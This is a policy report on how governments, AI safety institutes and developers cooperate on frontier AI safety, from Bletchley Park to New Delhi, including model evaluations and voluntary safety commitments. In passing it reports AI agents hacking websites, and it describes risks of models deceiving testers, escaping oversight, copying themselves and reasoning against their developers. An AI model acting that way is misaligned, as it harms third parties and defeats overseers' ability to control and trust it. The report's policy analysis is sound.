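# How AI developers and the US and Chinese AI safety institutes cooperate: the Bletchley Park and Singapore Consensus processes

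## The developers, the institutes and the forums

Since late 2023, governments, AI companies and scientists have set up several channels for working together on the risks of advanced AI. The oldest is a series of summits. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and both the United States and China signed the resulting declaration. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi hosted the later ones. In April 2025, Singapore's government began a separate process by inviting scientists from China, the West and elsewhere to agree on which safety research matters most. Their list is called the Singapore Consensus. Company pledges, state institutes that test AI models, and direct talks between Washington and Beijing have developed around these two processes. The best-known Chinese developers have not taken part in much of this work, although people all over the world run their models.

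### Who builds the models

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, though nobody has fixed a cut-off for "near". Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions against "a rotating cast of dozens" in China, which is a generous count if the test is closeness to the frontier. Five American and four Chinese companies appear repeatedly in the events below.

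Apart from nationality, the developers differ most in how they release their models. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Some developers keep the weights closed, on their own servers, and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Users like being able to adapt the model to their own needs, but they can also remove its guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out, and the developer cannot recall the published weights. The entries on weights in this table follow a list of models that Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiled in spring 2026.

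| Developer | Country | Models | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT | Flagships closed; gpt-oss-120b open |
| Anthropic | US | Claude | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini, Gemma | Gemini closed; Gemma open, with limits on use |
| Meta | US | Muse | Muse Spark closed |
| xAI | US | Grok | Grok 4 closed |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | Open |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Some open, some closed |
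| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Open, some with limits on use |
| Z.ai, also called Zhipu | China | GLM | Mostly open |

ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei train large models too.

### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods to test them. Its staff might instruct a model to break into a simulated computer network, or try to persuade it to help with a weapon after it refuses, and then report the results to the developer, the government or the public. Most institutes are not regulators and cannot issue licences or stop a company from releasing a model. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which also enforces rules on developers.

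This lack of power matters most for pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it. An institute has no legal right to see an unreleased model, so it needs the developer's consent. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run the model without that consent. In April 2026, the American institute evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro, whose weights were already public, by running the model itself on cloud-based chips.

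The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Commerce Department. It tests American models by agreement with their developers. It also tests Chinese models, and evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month the model came out.

UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is part of the British government's technology department and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests leading models before and after release, sometimes jointly with CAISI, its US counterpart, as in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

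The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), formed in February 2025, is a group of existing Chinese institutions that presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes.

China is not a member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

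### How far the Chinese models trail

Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. That range covers open-weight models from every country, but it is a reasonable estimate for Chinese ones because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. The team that runs the WeirdML benchmark reran its analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, on Chinese models alone and got nearly the same gap for the period since July 2024.

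"Eight months behind" means that the best open model today performs about as well as the best closed model did eight months ago. Open models could take more or less than eight months to match today's best closed model.

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from the choice of tests. The WeirdML team found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, or on very similar ones, which would raise their models' scores. The private figure may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosts to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

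CAISI (2026) found the same pattern in a single model. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the American frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's published benchmark scores had implied a lag of about 2 months. V4 Pro nearly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions (90% to 91%), but trailed it on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private (44% to 60%).

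CAISI combines such scores into one number using a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ, as if it were a student, and each task a difficulty δ, as if it were an exam question. It assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas, and scales the abilities so that every 200 points triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about twelve, so on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 times in 100.

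CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China's, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests it may have a political agenda. In CAISI's favour, it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek also makes more modest claims in its text than its tables suggest. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the company acknowledges a lag of 3 to 6 months in its technical paper.

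Other measurements fall in between. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, 29 May 2026) puts the average lag since January at four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. UK AISI found in July that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models in its earlier internal tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for the successor model, GLM-5.3. Four to eight months is a reasonable estimate for 2026 as a whole, though a single leaderboard can look quite different. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 briefly took first place in Arena's coding rankings in July.

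It is less clear whether the gap is widening. CAISI's chart shows that it is, while The Decoder cites an index by the firm Artificial Analysis on which it had held steady. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could reach nine months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, but Artificial Analysis had just changed its method in a way that somewhat disadvantaged the Chinese models. There are also signs of real delay. According to Reuters reporting in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai is behind schedule on its next flagship, and Moonshot expects longer gaps between major releases if it loses access to computing power abroad.

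### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify dialogues by who takes part. Track 1 dialogues are between governments. Track 2 dialogues are between private experts, such as professors or company scientists, who can propose ideas without committing anyone to them. Track 1.5 dialogues include both private experts and government officials, with the officials attending in a private capacity.

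The clearest Track 1 case is the series of meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in 2026. In September they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and an incident channel through which each side would warn the other of serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said that he expects the dialogue to cover the testing of advanced models before release, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). ("SI" is "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.) When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

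Singapore's meetings are harder to classify. A government organises them and staff of several state institutes contribute, but everyone contributes as an individual, so Track 1.5 is probably the closest label. The contributors in 2026 included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and ByteDance, but nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai.

China is also proposing its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which could be based in Shanghai. Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2025, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies.

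### Why cooperate with a rival, and why hesitate

People who favour cooperation usually begin with harms that cross borders. A terrorist who uses an AI model to help build a biological weapon threatens China as much as the United States, whichever country the model came from, and once the model's weights are public neither government can contain it alone. Accidents could also be worse between rivals than between friends. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its AI agents, programs that carry out online tasks by themselves, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. Competition also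 tempts companies to cut corners, since one that spends three more months on testing may lose its customers to one that does not, and governments face the same temptation on a larger scale. A shared rule would let each side be careful without falling behind the other. Casper and Mindermann add that sharing much safety research has few drawbacks, at least where it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property.

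Those on the other side worry partly about leaks. A good test of whether a model can hack is also a decent guide to training one to do so, and American companies already accuse Chinese ones of taking capabilities by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 owes its performance to the practice. Another worry is that the US could lose its lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that if US companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Qian replies in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, so the argument can justify waiting forever. Both positions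 concern slowing down, a much bigger step than comparing test methods or reporting accidents. The hardest objection to answer may be that promises are difficult to check. Neither government can easily see what a laboratory in the other country is training, and as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted, the White House announcement of the September agreement left open which incidents would count and what each side would have to disclose.

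### Main events, November 2023 to November 2026

The order of the three Trump–Xi meetings of 2026 in this table comes from The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit; Britain and the US announce AI safety institutes |
| 14 May 2024 | US and Chinese officials hold their first government talks on AI, in Geneva |
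| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit; companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises on managing risk |
| 16 November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi agree in Lima that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2024 | The institutes' Network starts work |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit; the US and Britain decline to sign the closing statement |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA launches; UK AISI takes its present name |
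| April 2025 | First Singapore meeting of scientists; the Singapore Consensus follows in May |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI |
| 1 November 2025 | Xi promotes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation |
| December 2025 | The Network drops "AI Safety Institutes" from its name; Britain becomes its coordinator |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
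| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing |
| 18–19 May 2026 | Second Singapore meeting; the revised Consensus follows in July |
| 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI publish their joint assessment of Kimi K3 |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Washington on an incident channel and an AI dialogue |
| 16 November 2026 | The US issues new limits on remote access to advanced chips |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

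## What governments agreed at the summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Each of the four summits ended with a written declaration that is not legally binding. A government that signs one states what it considers important and what it intends to do, but no court or inspector checks whether it does so. The declarations are still worth reading closely because they record what rival governments were willing to sign.

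### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited China to the first summit over objections from some in his own party. His predecessor Liz Truss wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that nobody could expect China to honour anything agreed there, given its attitude to international law, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*. Sunak replied that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

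China attended and signed the declaration, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The declaration contains very little that a country could break, which somewhat weakens Truss's objection. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories accept that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not. They are most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agree to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to write domestic policies that reflect them, though the policies may differ by country. They hold developers especially responsible for safety and encourage them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The only commitment with a date is to meet again in 2024.

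On the second day Sunak gathered a smaller group to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, and executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but neither China nor any Chinese company. China said its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting that day. Britain had not named China among the "like-minded" participants and would not explain why, according to a Reuters report reposted by the blog plawiuk (2023). So China helped to describe the problem on the first day but had no part in the statement on what governments and developers might do about it.

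Britain and the United States also announced their AI safety institutes at the summit. The participants set up a panel of experts to review the science, and the panel's review became the International AI Safety Report.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit, partly online. It produced three texts, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces in full.

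At the Seoul summit, leaders agreed on two texts, the Seoul Declaration and a Statement of Intent on safety science. The signatories were the same ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing on the second day at Bletchley Park. In the declaration, they call safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". In the Statement of Intent, they plan for their safety institutes to share information about models, monitor incidents and build tests together. The institutes' Network grew out of this plan. By then Japan, South Korea and Canada had also announced institutes, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS considered this growth one of the summit's two main achievements. Companies made their Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the same summit.

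The third text, the Ministerial Statement, is the most specific that any of the summits has produced. In it, ministers from 27 countries and the EU named two abilities that could make a model severely dangerous. These were giving terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and escaping human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out the thresholds at which such a model would pose a severe risk unless its developer added safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

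China signed none of the three. According to CSIS, the organisers had invited it only to the ministers' meeting, so it could not sign the leaders' texts. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement. One can only guess why. The ministers planned to share test data through their safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", and China may have stayed out because it had not yet formed a counterpart. It may also have disliked joining a plan that a smaller group had shaped the day before. It was probably not unwilling to discuss AI at all, since Chinese and American officials had met in Geneva on the subject a week earlier.

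### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and treated safety as one topic among several. The statement, in the text that the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, sets out six priorities:

- wider access to AI
- AI that is open, ethical and safe
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on jobs
- environmental sustainability
- international coordination

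The signatories launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. They also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency and called for a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. France and two UN agencies announced a separate coalition on sustainable AI.

The Paris statement does not include the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. The signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they promise to keep addressing are those to "information integrity", meaning roughly the spread of false or misleading material.

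China signed the communique, as did 57 other countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (Shivaram, 2025). He wanted to talk about opportunity, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. American officials had reportedly also objected to the wording on "sustainable and inclusive AI" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*).

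Britain gave nearly the opposite reason. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the text but found it too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. Downing Street denied that Britain was following the United States. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*) that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with.

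The British complaint is fair, because the text contains almost nothing about national security. It is less convincing as the whole explanation for Britain's refusal to sign, because a year later the same government signed a declaration in New Delhi that contains even less on both points Britain had raised.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India's summit was by far the largest. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reports that hundreds of thousands of people attended, although one participant found Chinese participation "almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year. China still endorsed the declaration, as did the United States, Britain and Russia.

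The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) gives the full text of the declaration, which has seven themes, from access to computing to energy efficiency. Under most of them the signatories "take note of" something that India or its partners had prepared: a charter on spreading AI more widely, a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy, a network of scientific institutions, principles for retraining workers. In diplomatic language, taking note of a document means acknowledging it without promising to follow it. The section on security mentions a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that is voluntary to use and is the closest the text comes to safety work.

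The leaders do not seem to have argued much over the wording in New Delhi itself. A draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final text almost word for word. Fortune (2026) reported that the final version still came out a day later than expected, on the Saturday. The only large blank in the draft was the list of endorsing countries, so India may have used the extra day to collect their names.

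The United States' signature was a surprise, because Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said in New Delhi that the country "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, pointed out that the declaration deals with cooperation in other areas and refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in about three pages. The United States could therefore sign the declaration without accepting international rules.

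Critics called the declaration too generic to protect the public, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). In *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, Sharma (2026) conceded that the wording was inevitably broad because so many parties had to agree on it. He still thought it a great sign that the main powers had all endorsed it, and that Israel and Iran had both signed, as had Russia and Ukraine.

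The declaration does not name a next host. Switzerland plans to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### Who signed what

The table counts the signatories listed on each text at or soon after its summit. Some countries signed later. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, and the New Delhi total rose from 89 to 91, according to Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact*.

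| Text | Signatories | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing, 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and companies | Took part | Not included | Took part |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Not invited to the leaders' session | Signed |
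| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Refused | Signed | Refused |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The United States and China have both signed only two of the summit declarations, the first from Bletchley Park and the latest from New Delhi. Specific promises seem to make it harder to get both countries to sign. China did not sign the ministers' text from Seoul, which was the most detailed, while nearly everyone signed the New Delhi text, which asks for almost nothing. Bletchley Park doesn't quite fit this pattern, since both countries accepted strong language about catastrophic harm there. But governments can agree that a danger exists much more easily than they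 can agree on where it begins, which ministers tried to do in Seoul.

### Did the summits move from safety to investment?

The word "risk", including its plural, occurs 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi Declaration, which doesn't contain the word "safety" either. Word counts are a crude measure, since a text can deal with a danger under another name, and the New Delhi Declaration does discuss "security" and "trustworthy" AI. But it doesn't mention biological weapons or models that escape human control in any wording. In Seoul, less than two years earlier, 27 governments had described both.

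The second half describes the texts less accurately. The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the word "investment". It is mainly about access: cheaper computing, open-source applications, trained workers, and benefits that reach poorer countries. The investment happened outside the declarations. French organisers hoped their summit would bring money into Europe's AI industry, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Fortune, whose headline credited New Delhi with a $200 billion boost, called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". So the governments' agreements moved from safety to access, while the business side of the summits grew.

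The organisers never accepted that they were abandoning safety. In Seoul, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, presented the wider agenda as a chance to bring existing efforts together and promote global standards. In Paris, Emmanuel Macron openly argued against Vance that AI needs rules to move forward. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported that India's government presented its summit as a way to advance AI inclusively and responsibly. Companies also made new voluntary commitments there.

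This reply has a good argument behind it. Most of the countries at the New Delhi summit have no frontier developer to regulate, and being left out of the technology may well be a more pressing problem for them than a model that deceives its testers. A summit on frontier safety alone would give them little reason to come. But the organisers presented the new subjects as additions to frontier safety, which by 2026 had nearly disappeared from the agreed text. The governments could have addressed access to computing without dropping the thresholds.

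### The International AI Safety Report

One piece of work from Bletchley Park did continue, an expert review of the science of AI. Sunak had proposed a global panel to carry it out, loosely modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced that the countries present had agreed to nominate experts and that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, had agreed to chair the first report. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The British government provides the secretariat.

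The report collects existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the known safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations. Independent researchers write it under Bengio's direction, then send drafts to the governments' nominees, senior academic advisers and reviewers in companies and civil society. These people can object and suggest changes, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in.

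That last step is an important difference from the IPCC, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio's team can work faster, and no government can strike out a finding it dislikes. But a government that backs the report has only supported the process and put forward an expert, so it can later say truthfully that it never agreed to any particular conclusion.

Chinese experts take part mainly as advisers. For the 2025 edition, China's nominee was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, were among the senior advisers. This lets Chinese scientists suggest corrections to drafts and gives the Chinese government a stake in the result, but it does not open Chinese developers' models to outside review.

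About 30 countries and international organisations backed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, including China, Britain and the EU. The United States had nominated an expert for the previous edition but declined to back this one, as Bengio confirmed when it was published. This reversed the American and Chinese positions at the Seoul summit less than two years earlier, where the United States had signed every agreement and China had signed none.

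It is hard to show that the report influenced the later summits. In Seoul, the ministers looked forward to the full edition and planned to keep producing such reports together. The full edition appeared on time, less than two weeks before the Paris summit, but the Paris signatories did not mention it in their statement. The New Delhi signatories did not mention the second edition either. Such reports can still help the officials and scientists who read them, but governments have not based an agreement on one at any summit since Seoul.

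### The United Nations route

The Paris signatories did endorse a different scientific panel, under the United Nations. UN members had committed in the 2024 Global Digital Compact to set up this panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. China supports both, and in its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 it called for the UN to be the main channel for such work.

Beijing has clear reasons to prefer this route. The hosts at Bletchley Park and in Seoul decided which meetings China could attend, but China has a seat at the UN by right and often works there with the large group of developing countries, many of which also felt left out of the early summits. In a speech published by the UN, António Guterres, the secretary-general, makes a similar case for the organisation when he warns against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots".

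Washington objects to the UN having such a role at all. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The United States signed in New Delhi within days of that vote. The Trump administration evidently doesn't mind international texts on AI as long as they don't set up an institution that could claim to guide policy.

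The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from 37 countries, who serve three-year terms independently of governments and companies. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. A fuller report is due in 2027.

The panel covers much more than the International AI Safety Report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency, lists seven areas, including economics, human rights, culture and child safety. Both also cover the risks of advanced models. The panel found few methods for controlling highly autonomous systems, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, and found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to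 assess the most capable models. It estimated that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent.

Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings that had broad scientific agreement (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). That makes the findings harder to dismiss, but it also makes the panel slow to report new or disputed dangers. The panel itself recognises that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

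Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, also describes a political difficulty in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments want scientific advice that takes account of political realities, but scientists must be free of political influence to be believed. A panel that leans too far either way loses its authority. Bengio's safety report has the same problem in a milder form, since its writers answer to no assembly of states. But the UN panel has a better claim to speak to every country, and its preliminary report went to all 193 UN members.

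The Global Dialogue, the political half of the arrangement, brings governments together to exchange views on AI but has no power to make rules. The UN scheduled the first session for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, less than a week after the preliminary report came out, and the second for 2027 in New York.

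## What developers have promised, and whether they kept to it

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers planned to work out when a model becomes too dangerous. Sixteen companies promised to set their own threshold for this and to hold back any model they could not keep below it. The UK government called these promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a "world-first" because the signatories came from China and the Middle East as well as the West.

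### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The companies made eight commitments, reproduced in full in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under the first, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider how well its safeguards work and, where appropriate, what outside evaluators have found.

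The company then sets thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable without further safeguards. It explains how it chose them, gives examples of situations that would cross them, and monitors how close its models are getting. It sets out in advance which safeguards it will use and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

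The other commitments are to keep improving these methods, to assign named roles and enough resources to the work, and to report on it publicly. A company may withhold information that would increase the risk, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighs the benefit to society. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking its work. The only promise with a deadline was that each company would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025.

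The company does almost all the judging under this arrangement. It chooses the thresholds (its home government may advise), measures its own models against them and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It can also change its approach later, as long as it publishes its reasons. The promise to stop is still surprisingly strong for a voluntary one, because it has no exception for a company whose rivals continue.

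Nine of the original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, now better known as Z.ai, from China. In February 2025, MLex (2025) reported that four more had joined: Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China.

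Three of the twenty companies are Chinese, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not among them. They may not have refused outright. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that the people who drafted the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, and it does not attribute their absence to a lack of interest.

### The Chinese pledge

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a pledge organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, provides the alliance's secretariat. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories. The pledge therefore included several large developers that had not signed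 the Seoul commitments.

CAICT and other members of CnAISDA, the Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes, published an expanded version in July 2025. Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) reprints it in Chinese and English. The expanded version has seven commitments, and the main additions concern international cooperation and the misuse of AI in high-risk fields.

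AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. That may not mean much, because CnAISDA's members launched the new version in their own name and the published text lists no companies.

The Carnegie Endowment and AI Frontiers stress how similar the Chinese pledge is to the Seoul commitments. The table compares the Seoul text with the Chinese version of July 2025.

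| Subject | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Chinese pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | By a specialist team, before each release or update |
| Thresholds | Set levels of intolerable risk, explain them and check for breaches | Set "realistic" risk baselines; no duty to explain them |
| When safeguards fall short | Do not develop or deploy the model | Have a process for reducing risks; no promise to stop |
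| Transparency | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 and report on progress | Disclose safety practices and each model's abilities, limits and risks; no deadline |
| Outside testing | Consider outside results "as appropriate"; explain what part outsiders play | No promise |
| Open-weight models | Protect weights that are still unreleased | Take suitable safety measures when releasing a model openly |

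The two texts are close on red-teaming and openness. They differ most on setting risk thresholds and stopping when a model exceeds them, which are central to the Seoul commitments. A Chinese signatory could find that its model helps people build weapons, work on the problem for a while, and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments. The Chinese companies also mainly test for ordinary reliability in fields such as education, medicine and finance.

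The Chinese text is more concrete in some places. Signatories promise to encrypt business data, check for poisoned training data and regularly attack their own systems to find vulnerabilities. They also accept some responsibility for open releases, which the Seoul signatories hardly addressed even though Meta and Mistral were publishing model weights at the time.

CAICT said it would encourage signatories to disclose what they had done, and would test and verify it. In July 2025 it rated fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, and put nine at medium risk and only four lower, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But most of the results CAICT reports are anonymous, so outsiders cannot use them to check whether a particular company is keeping its promises.

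### Who published a framework

A safety framework is a company policy on dangerous models, and its main part is a set of if-then rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal form of these rules. The company names a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and pairs it with a measurable standard of protection. If a model reaches the danger level, the company must meet the protection standard, and if it can't, it must pause.

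Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes two thresholds that Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework set for models that do AI research. A model reaches the lower one when it substantially accelerates AI progress beyond historical rates, and the higher one when it can fully automate the work of an AI research team. Google DeepMind also set two levels for reasoning that a model might use to work against its developers. It required automated monitoring at the lower level and was still looking for an approach to the higher one.

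By March 2025, a month after the deadline, eleven of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, though xAI had only a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a policy for AI that runs on its devices. The other seven, including all three Chinese signatories, had published nothing.

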